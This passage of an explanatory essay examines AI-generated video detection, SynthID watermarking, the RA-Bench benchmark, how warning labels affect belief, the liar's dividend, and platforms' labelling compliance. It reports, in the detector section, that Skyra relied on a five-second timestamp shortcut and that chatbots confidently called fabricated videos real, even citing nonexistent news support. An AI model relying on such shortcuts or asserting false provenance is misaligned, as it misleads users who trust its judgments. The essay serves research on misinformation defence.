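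The best published results are for still pictures. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports Google's own test of SynthID-O, the version it supplies to partner companies. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of watermarks after worst-case edits, compared with 83.37% for the next-best method. Watermarks in video may well be harder to detect, because platforms usually compress video more heavily.

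### What a missing mark means

SynthID has spread well beyond Google. In 2025, NVIDIA began using it on video from a preview of its Cosmos models, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID marks for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs and Kakao as partners. The number of marked images and videos rose from 100 billion in May to more than 180 billion in October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

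That total does not show how many of the files are videos. OpenAI's announcement mentions only images and audio, and OpenAI says its public checking tool supports images, audio files and PDFs. The known users for video are mainly Google and, to some extent, NVIDIA.

In October 2026 Google opened its own checking tool to everyone. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the tool recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and will soon recognise Apple's. For a video, it shows which segments contain the mark. Like the disclosure checkers that California requires, it cannot tell real footage from a synthetic clip that has no readable mark. Rijo notes that heavy compression can damage a mark, and that some clips were made before their maker adopted SynthID. Determined editing can also remove marks, and Gowal and colleagues accept that "achieving perfect security is impossible".

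A missing mark is therefore only weak evidence that a clip is authentic. Suppose 30% of the synthetic clips in circulation have a mark that the tool can read, and an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that a clip is synthetic. If the tool finds no mark, the chance falls to about 7%. The chance is probably higher for a clip that would benefit a forger, who can choose a generator that adds no mark. The new laws on marking should increase the share of synthetic clips with readable marks, though less so among forgers' clips.

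Finding a mark is much stronger evidence, because false alarms are rare. But a mark, like a signed record of AI editing, can appear on real footage that somebody has only sharpened with AI. Someone might also try to forge a mark on real footage to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues suggest also checking for a fingerprint. If Google's database has no record of similar generated content, the mark is suspect.

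The tool also gives Google considerable control over who can check what. Its terms set daily limits and ban automated bulk checks. A journalist can easily check one suspicious clip, but a researcher who wanted to estimate how much video on TikTok is synthetic would need Google's permission.

### How detectors learn

To train a detector, researchers collect thousands of clips they already know to be real or synthetic. The detector scores each clip, and training adjusts its internal settings until synthetic clips tend to score higher than real ones. The researchers then choose a threshold above which the detector flags a clip as synthetic. Raising it reduces false alarms on real footage but lets more synthetic clips through.

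The program will use whatever separates real from synthetic clips in its training collection, whether or not it is a genuine sign of AI. If every synthetic clip lasted exactly five seconds and the real ones varied, the program could get a perfect score by checking length.

Even a genuine sign of synthetic video may be specific to one generator. An older model might leave a faint grid in areas of flat colour, for example, and a detector that relied on the grid would miss clips from a newer model that did not produce it. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) separates ten generators from a held-out group that includes Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, but acknowledges that some held-out generators belong to the same families as some of the ten. A detector can do well on a held-out generator because it has trained on a close relative.

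### What happened on RA-Bench

Liang and colleagues built RA-Bench, the most demanding of the 2026 tests. It has 17,886 videos, of which 1,830 are real clips of wars, disasters, political events and similar subjects. Nine generators, four of them open-weight, made the other 16,056. Each generator received the first frame and a written description of a real clip, and produced its own version of what happened next. The researchers removed the sound and encoded every file in the same way, so that a detector could not use file format to tell real videos from generated ones.

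The RA-Bench study first tested seven conventional detectors, some of which examine single frames and some the motion between them. Such detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic clip a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The seven had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier tests, but on RA-Bench their average for each video generator was between 0.44 and 0.57.

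When Liang and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of real clips triggered a false alarm, the seven detectors caught an average of 6.7% of clips from open-weight generators and 4.4% from closed ones. A program that flagged 5% of all clips at random would do about as well. In 26 of the 63 pairings of detector and generator, the real clips tended to score higher than the synthetic ones, which suggests that some features the detectors had learned to treat as signs of synthetic video were now more typical of real video.

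The researchers also tested general-purpose AI models not specifically trained for this task, and two detectors built by training such models further on labelled clips. One of these detectors, Skyra, comes in two versions. The table gives accuracy on an even mix of real and synthetic clips, in rounded percentages. "Uncertain" answers from people count as wrong.

| Who or what judged | Average | Hardest generator | Easiest generator |
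|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 56 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 54 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 51 | 57 |
| Skyra-RL, with timestamps | 69 | 52 | 81 |
| Skyra-RL, without timestamps | 55 | 30 | 61 |
| BusterX++ | 50 | 49 | 51 |

GPT-5.5 and BusterX++ scored poorly because they classified nearly every clip as real. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have successors that may do better. Some smaller models were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. One version of Qwen flagged 85% of synthetic clips when the researchers asked for a simple verdict, but only 5.5% when they asked for a diagnosis first.

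Skyra's score, apparently the best in the table, depended on a shortcut very similar to the five-second example. Skyra receives 16 frames from a clip and the time of each, and in its training data a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was associated with one of the two answers. Skyra-RL caught 38% of one generator's clips when they varied in length, but 98% when the researchers had the same generator make every clip about five seconds long. When they gave Skyra the same 16 frames with plain numbers instead of times, most of its advantage disappeared.

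People were about as accurate as the best software and struggled with some of the same generators. Without knowing where the clips came from, twenty reviewers recognised as synthetic 69% of those from open-weight generators, 53% of those from closed ones and 41% of those from Seedance 2.0. Five separate reviewers judged each of 633 synthetic clips to be real. Gemini's accuracy fell to about 55% on these clips and the matching real ones, so software was least helpful with the clips that people found hardest to judge.

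Some detectors catch fewer fakes when the forger starts with more real material. BusterX++ and two versions of Skyra, each version tested with and without timestamps, caught an average of 70.5% of the clips that one generator made from text alone. The average fell to 42.7% when the generator started from a real first frame, and to 28.3% when it also had a real last frame.

Sharing weakened detection further. Liang and colleagues took 150 real clips and their synthetic counterparts and imitated the changes video undergoes as people share it. Before any changes, the same five set-ups caught 46% of the synthetic clips. Re-encoding alone reduced this to 30%. Adding a fake news badge, which left the scene itself unchanged, reduced it to 14%. With lower resolution and eight frames a second as well, the detectors caught 1.4%. Few platforms would reduce video to eight frames a second, so the 30%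 is probably a better guide to an ordinary upload. A platform can avoid some of this loss by running its detector before it re-encodes the file, but not if the clip has already passed through other apps.

### Better results on other collections

Detectors have done much better on another benchmark, AIGVDBench, which *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) introduced. It balances the characteristics of its clips to make comparisons between detectors fairer. Liang and colleagues quote AIGVDBench results for six of their seven conventional detectors on clips from an LTX model. The six averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on those clips, but only 0.60 on the LTX clips in RA-Bench.

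Both sets of clips came from LTX generators, though perhaps different versions, so an unfamiliar generator may not be the whole explanation. RA-Bench also used different real footage and different subjects, and prepared its files differently. A change in any of these can apparently make a detector fail, so it is hard for buyers to predict from a published score how well a detector will work on their own clips.

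The strongest evidence in favour of detectors comes from *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026), whose detector analyses video at its native scale. It averaged an AUROC of 0.976 across several generators. On a separate collection of 4,335 videos from seven generators, it correctly classified 96.3% of synthetic clips and 98.2% of real ones. This shows that a detector can work on generators it was not trained on. But the seven include Pika 1.5 and Kling 1.5, which are older than the generators in RA-Bench, and Liang and colleagues did not test this detector on RA-Bench. Testing it there, before and after the simulated sharing, would show how much its accuracy depends on older generators and clean files.

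### Asking a chatbot

Many people who doubt a clip ask a chatbot about it. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how well this works. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes 20 videos that NewsGuard made with Sora to illustrate false claims, such as one of an airline employee throwing a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. NewsGuard's analysts uploaded each video to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot.

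| Chatbot | Missed without the visible Sora logo | Missed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a miss, which seems harsh, since "I can't tell" is a better answer than a wrong one. But only 2.5% to 13% of tests produced a response acknowledging that the chatbot could not detect AI content. ChatGPT and Gemini responded that news sources supported a fabricated video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. Grok interpreted the logo on one clip as that of "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

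The test included no real videos, so it does not measure how often the chatbots mistake real footage for synthetic. The sample is also small, with two questions about each of 20 clips, but all three chatbots had miss rates above 75%, which is too high to attribute to chance.

Gemini correctly identified all five images from Google's generator, even without their visible marks. It probably succeeded because it can check for Google's SynthID watermark, which Sora videos do not carry. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated. A chatbot's answer is therefore much stronger evidence when it reports finding a watermark than when it relies on visual details such as lighting.

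### How good a detector could ever be

Better training could fix some of these failures, but there is also a mathematical limit on how well any detector can perform. One measure of a detector's performance is the share of synthetic clips it flags minus the share of real clips it flags. The highest value any possible detector could achieve is called the total variation distance, or TV, between synthetic and real footage. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if some detector can separate them perfectly.

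By definition, no detector can catch a share of synthetic clips that exceeds its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of real clips can catch at most 15% of synthetic ones. Averaging this limit over every possible false positive rate gives a ceiling on AUROC, which Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2023 in a paper on AI-written text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

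| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most synthetic clips caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 15% |

As generators improve, the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic video should fall, lowering the highest score any detector can reach. But current detectors seem to be well below that ceiling. Human reviewers in RA-Bench flagged 60.3% of synthetic clips and 22.8% of real ones. TV is at least as large as the difference between those rates, so it must be at least 0.375 for that collection, which puts the ceiling at 0.80 or higher. The conventional detectors averaged no more than 0.57 on any generator. For now, their weakness comes mostly from what they have learned rather than from the theoretical limit.

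Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in 2023 that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-generated text increases with the amount of text. The same reasoning applies to longer clips and to several clips from one source. Suppose a poor test flags 55% of synthetic clips and 45% of real ones. If someone tests 101 independent clips from each account and flags the account when most of its clips are flagged, they will flag about 84% of accounts that post only synthetic clips and 16% of those that post only real ones.

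This reply is sound, but it helps more against an account that posts AI video every day than against a single forged clip. The frames of one clip closely resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred separate clips. If a better generator halves the gap between the two rates, the test also needs about four times as many clips to be equally reliable.

A generator's maker can keep its synthetic footage distinguishable from real footage, however realistic it becomes, by adding a watermark that never occurs naturally. This only works for generators whose makers cooperate.

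### When most uploads are real

Like a suspicious viewer, even a good detector can be wrong in most of its flags when most footage is real. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 2% of which are synthetic, and its detector catches 90% of those at a false positive rate of 5%. It will correctly flag 18,000 of the 20,000 synthetic clips. It will also flag 49,000 of the 980,000 real ones, so only 27% of its flags are right:

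18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 49,000) ≈ 27%

The table compares this with a detector that has a much lower false positive rate, and with two measured results.

| Detector | Synthetic clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, false positive rate 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| Catches 90%, false positive rate 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| *Preserving Forgery Artifacts*, on seven generators | 19,260 | 17,640 | 52% |
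| Average conventional detector, on RA-Bench's closed generators | 880 | 49,000 | 2% |

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than catching the last few fakes. But a platform that lowers it by raising the detection threshold also lets more synthetic clips through. Only a detector that separates real from synthetic video very well could do this and still catch 90% of the fakes.

Unlike a detector, a watermark reader wrongly flags few clips but misses synthetic ones that have no mark it can read. If a quarter of the synthetic uploads contained SynthID marks, and the reader performed as well on video as Google's researchers found for still pictures, it would correctly flag about 5,000 clips and wrongly flag 980. About 84% of its flags would be right, but it would miss the other 15,000 synthetic clips. A platform would do best to label clips automatically when the reader finds a mark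 and send those flagged only by a detector to human reviewers. With the first detector in the table, at two minutes a clip, human review would still take about 2,200 hours for every million uploads.

Detectors are more useful to a newsroom or a court, which usually examines a clip because somebody already doubts it. If half the clips that reach a news desk are synthetic, the same detector, with its 5% false positive rate, is right about 95% of the time when it flags a clip. But about one in ten of the clips it does not flag would still be synthetic, so an editor would have to check those by other means.

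## Whether labels change what viewers believe

Once software has identified a synthetic clip, a platform can label it, but the label works only if viewers notice it, understand it and adjust what they believe. Most of the evidence comes from online surveys in which researchers made sure people saw the label, and much of it concerns still pictures. Recent experiments on video show that a fake can keep influencing people who know it is fake.

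### Noticing the label

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, showed viewers a warning by itself for at least five seconds before a video began. They note that real labels are often subtle and easy to miss, so platforms should probably expect weaker results. If, for example, only 30% of viewers notice a label, its average effect across the audience is 30% of its effect on those who notice it.

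Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs carried a credit, and some AI images carried a label. Participants later remembered poorly where the picture came from, and many thought even the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes. Demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought they had seen an AI image, even when the photograph was real.

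### What people take a label to mean

The label "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, while "misleading" warns about its effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared such wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) reports a similar test in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw six AI images and six real photographs and judged whether the events shown had happened.

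The table gives the change in belief in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.27 means that about 61% of people who saw the label were more sceptical than the average person who did not. If the label had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
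| | "False" | −0.23 |
| | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | Digitally altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| | AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
| | "Misleading" | −0.28 |

In October 2023, the label "Manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did. The German experiment did not find that "Misleading" reduced belief more than "AI-generated". But the small print under its "Misleading" label also said that AI had generated the media, so the experiment shows only that people who knew AI had made a picture did not become more sceptical when told it might mislead them. By 2025, many people may have been treating "AI-generated" as a warning in itself.

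The wording seems to make more difference to what people do. In both American experiments, labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. This helps honest creators who have to disclose AI use, but it makes such labels a weak tool for slowing the spread of fakes.

Viewers may also treat a label on an image as a judgment on the claim that accompanies it. If a museum labels its reconstruction of a shipwreck as AI-generated, some visitors may conclude that the ship never sank. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labels on AI images made people less willing to believe and share political news posts, even when the posts were true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of belief in true claims in *That's another doom I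 haven't thought about*. Their participants also became more likely to believe false claims that came with real, unlabelled photographs. Viewers could believe the false Miami caption on the real Jakarta clip for the same reason.

Other results conflict with these. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which labels persuaded people that AI had made an image, whether or not it had, but did not change whether they thought it was true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and true ones less credible. Those posts were text, and I would not expect a label to make false footage more credible, since people treat a video as evidence and a science post as an explanation.

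Disclosure can also hurt honest creators. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Giving a reason may help. In another study the paper cites, people responded better to AI news images when the publisher said it used them to protect somebody's privacy than when it cited cost or gave only a disclaimer. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs.

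### Warned and still influenced

Someone who believes a confession is fake should not use it as evidence of guilt. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether people follow this rule.

The first two experiments, in November 2022 and April 2023, used a face-swapped video of a fictional local official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. The third, in September 2024, used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed real versions with an actor and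 showed the same warnings before them.

The table shows the share of people who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (2023) | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real (2023) | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake (2024) | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real (2024) | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

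For comparison, a control group in 2023 watched the official's video with the noise of a slot machine covering the confession, and only 10.4% of them judged him guilty on the strength of it. Participants also rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was 2.14 for the deepfake with no warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed

(2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 63%

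of the deepfake's influence. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, so this is a rough figure.

People who did not believe the warning accounted for only some of the video's remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The official was fictional, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge, so participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story. And people who think a clip is probably fake can reasonably give it a little weight. Suppose a viewer would put the chance of guilt at 10% without the confession and 95% with a real one, and is 70% sure that the clip is fake. The chance of guilt is then

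0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 95% ≈ 36%

That is well above 10%, but it does not justify a verdict of guilty, so uncertainty probably explains only part of what happened.

Among warned viewers who thought the deepfake was fake, only 42%, 43% and 20% in the three experiments gave the warning as a reason. Most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. Better generators leave fewer defects, and I worry that a warning may persuade fewer people when they can see nothing wrong.

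Spearing and colleagues ran larger versions of the test in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning lowered belief in his guilt by roughly 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second (converted from the published test statistics). Both effects were much larger than those of the picture labels. But people who saw both the warning and the clip still believed more strongly in his guilt than people who never saw the clip.

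In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even the warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the clip's influence.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. The briefing offered no other suspect, so the discredited accusation was the only explanation available. If they are right, a label that links to an account of what happened should work better than one that only calls the clip fake, though neither experiment tested this.

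Deepfakes of well-known people can have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* (2026) covers a study in which American and Dutch participants watched altered videos of the politicians Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma. The participants found the videos far less believable than the genuine ones, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards.

A lack of effect is not always a failure, however. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans written policy arguments. Of those who saw an authorship label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not make the arguments less persuasive. That seems reasonable, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas footage of a bribe is useless as evidence if no camera recorded it.

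### When the missing label is reassuring

Labels can also change how people see clips that have none. Suppose a feed contains six real clips and four fakes. With no labels, a viewer who knows this should give any clip a 40% chance of being fake. If the platform then labels three of the fakes, only one of the seven unlabelled clips is fake, so the chance for each of those falls to about 14%. The viewer then has good reason to trust all seven more, including the fake that the platform missed.

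The reasoning goes wrong if viewers overestimate how many fakes the platform catches. If the platform had labelled only one of the four fakes, three of the nine unlabelled clips would be fake, and a viewer who assumed it had caught most of the fakes would trust the unlabelled clips far too much.

Putting warnings on some headlines can make people more likely to believe the others. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020, after testing fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues' restatement of the first experiment, a warning lowered belief in a headline by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in headlines without a warning by 0.011. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

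Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images carried one. The labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.09 and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. When the researchers analysed unlabelled real photographs and unlabelled AI images separately, the increase was significant for the photographs (0.024) but not for the AI images (0.011). A larger increase for real photographs would be desirable, but the sample was too small to establish that the two increases differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports much larger experiments in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content look more authentic.

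These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform has to label before it does more good than harm. If every labelled fake loses 0.091 of belief and every missed one gains 0.019, total belief in fakes falls as long as labels reach more than

0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.091) ≈ 17%

of them. The 2020 figures give about 26%. Neither threshold looks very demanding, even though platforms miss a good deal. But the fakes that a platform misses probably include more of the determined forgeries.

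Evidence from video is almost absent. *Deepfakes* (2024), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, looked for unintended consequences of warnings about deepfakes, but with only 163 participants it could easily have missed an effect this small. A common rule of thumb for an experiment with two groups is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

For an effect of 0.057, that is about 4,900 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if each person judges several clips.

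### Crying "deepfake"

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out that supporters of the person in a recording can also dismiss it as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real incident in which a politician said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story or video fake. The politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true in one version and blamed political opponents in another. Two of the experiments included video. The table shows how much the statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

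| Politician's claim | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

The false claims worked against text but mostly failed against video. They did work against video just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the second. Schiff and colleagues concluded that video was still too believable for most denials to succeed. That may have been true in 2022, but both experiments predate Veo 3 by more than two years.

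Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different answer in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. The two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 for leadership when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

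The false claim also made people more inclined to think that somebody had manipulated the video, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage. Much of the rest may exist because apologising hurts politicians by confirming the accusation. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence instead, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Even viewers who read one politician's apology, in which he admitted that the video was real, were unsure on average, placing it at 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided".

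General warnings about deepfakes may increase the dividend. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, reminding people that deepfakes exist lowered the official's average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49 when the confession was real, although it did not make them significantly more likely to call the video fake. A guilty official could therefore benefit from a public awareness campaign without denying anything. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings altogether, and their results support that advice.

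### Google's warning about too many labels

When Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2026, Massin, who heads its government affairs work with EU institutions, warned that too many "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" would make it harder for people to get clear context. She may be right, but she cited no evidence, and Google has an obvious interest in having fewer disclosure duties.

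One clip could carry several notices, such as a platform's label, a creator's declaration and the EU icon. The closest test is the December 2023 experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which some labels combined two messages. Their published averages imply that "AI-generated" alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations and "could mislead people" alone by about 0.21. Together they lowered it by 0.34, more than either did alone but less than the sum of their separate effects.

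Vague labels may be a bigger problem than multiple ones. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested clear, ambiguous and missing labels on 760 people in simulated Bilibili and TikTok feeds. They describe the ambiguous labels as "heuristic barriers" that affected whether people avoided the information. A label such as "AI info" could well have this effect, since viewers can't tell from it whether AI was used to generate the scene or to remove some noise.

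Labels could also become so common that people stop reading them, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. This risk is the most plausible version of Google's objection, particularly if most labels end up on trivial edits. But it is an argument for labelling fewer things more clearly, which Google is in a good position to do because it owns YouTube.

### Labels on fakes or marks on real footage

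Marking authentic footage could reduce the implied truth effect, because a clip with no mark would no longer look approved. When Pennycook's team added a "Verified" label to some true headlines in a 2020 study, the extra trust in unmarked headlines disappeared.

*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed 204 people labelled videos of President Biden, some real and some fake. Participants later identified 93.8% of the fakes correctly but only 84.2% of the real clips. Labels on both kinds of clip can evidently work when people read them, though "real" seems harder to remember or believe. In the study by Adena and colleagues, many people still thought the real photograph was AI-generated despite its photo credit, which suggests that a discreet mark of authenticity will not be enough.

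A mark on real footage can also help to rebut a false denial, which a label on fakes cannot do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this as a problem of inference and finds that once cameras sign most real recordings, a liar gains nothing by denying a signed one but gains more than before by denying an unsigned one. The result for signed recordings assumes that the audience checks and trusts signatures, so for now it applies better in court than on a social media feed. The result for unsigned recordings would hurt witnesses whose phones are too old to sign what they film.

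For the next few years, it probably makes sense to put prominent labels on clips known to be synthetic and a badge on signed footage. I would put no warning on the many other clips, because most of them are real.

### An experiment on a real feed

Only a platform can find out how labels affect people who are not expecting a test. It would have to randomly assign accounts to see no labels, labels on synthetic clips, badges on signed real clips, or both labels and badges. Comparing labelled and unlabelled clips that are already online would not isolate the effect of the labels, because the clips differ in too many other ways. The platform could also vary the size of the label and the share of known fakes that receive one.

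A few days later, it would ask a random sample of users in each group whether certain events had happened. The questions would cover labelled and unlabelled fakes, real clips, and true stories illustrated with AI. It would also ask whether people remembered seeing a label, and count what they shared. Researchers would use only fakes already in circulation, and tell participants the truth afterwards.

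The experiment would need to be large. If the implied truth effect is 0.057 standard deviations among people who notice labels, and 30% notice them, the average effect is about 0.017 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb above, detecting it would take roughly 55,000 people in each group, which is more than most universities could recruit but a tiny fraction of YouTube's audience. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* is a partial precedent. It is a registered trial on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, with one control group and four groups that see different AI labels.

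Some countries' laws require labels, which would rule out an unlabeled group there, but a platform could still compare a small label with a large one. Outside researchers should hold the data, since a platform that sells AI video tools has a stake in the result. If labels reduced belief in labeled fakes by much more than they increased belief in fakes the platform missed, and reduced belief in true stories only a little, there would be a good case for requiring them everywhere. If only the badges helped people tell what had happened, platforms and regulators would do better to focus on getting real footage signed.

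## Whether compulsion changes what firms do

A law that requires marks and labels helps viewers only if companies obey it. Tests from October 2025 and March 2026 show how well companies kept their own promises to mark and label AI content. The EU and California began to enforce marking duties only in August 2026, so there is little evidence from after that, and most of it doesn't measure what the earlier tests did.

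### Before the deadlines

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice. The notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

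Each platform received the file with the record still in it and could have read the record and shown a label before removing it, so the removal does not explain the missing labels. Seven platforms apparently ignored information they had. Removing the record also left people who later downloaded the clip unable to inspect its origin.

A single clip can't show how often a platform fails, but Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger audit that month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images but labelled only 55%. TikTok labelled output from its own tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which should be the easiest case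 because the same company controls the generator and the platform.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14% (15 of 105). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

IPTC describes which generators' files each platform recognised. The table combines its account with Indicator's totals, and the entries marked "probably" are inferences.

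| Files made with | LinkedIn | Pinterest | YouTube | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tools (C2PA record) | All labelled | All labelled | All labelled | Probably none |
| Google tools (more complex C2PA record) | All labelled | None | Probably about half | Probably none |
| Meta tools (IPTC tag, no C2PA record) | None | Labelled | None | Some |
| All three | 67% | 67% | About 50% | 14% |

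Judging by LinkedIn's and Pinterest's totals, tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta each supplied about a third of the files. YouTube labelled half of the files overall, including all of OpenAI's and none of Meta's, so it must have labelled about half of those from Google, its owner. Instagram seems to read the IPTC tag but not C2PA records. If 35 of its 105 files came from Meta's tools, it missed at least 20 of those 35.

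In most of these failures, the platform ignored a mark that was present. LinkedIn labelled every Google file, so the files had usable records, but Pinterest labelled none of them. With Meta's files, Pinterest labelled all of them and LinkedIn none. Some marks may have disappeared before upload, though, since Indicator found that the device used for uploading affected the result. In an earlier test, an Indicator reporter cropped the visible logo off a Sora clip and posted it to Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, and none of them labelled it. Cropping can also remove metadata, which may be why YouTube missed this clip after flagging the Post's.

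In other cases, the video was never marked. The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor Content Credentials. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read marks but used the data only internally, without showing it to viewers.

Lawmakers need a different rule for each failure. A duty on AI companies would have fixed the developer version of Sora, but it would not have helped with the Google files that Pinterest ignored. California's platform duty, which starts in January 2027, addresses that second problem, but the EU's Article 50 does not.

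### Checking tools after August

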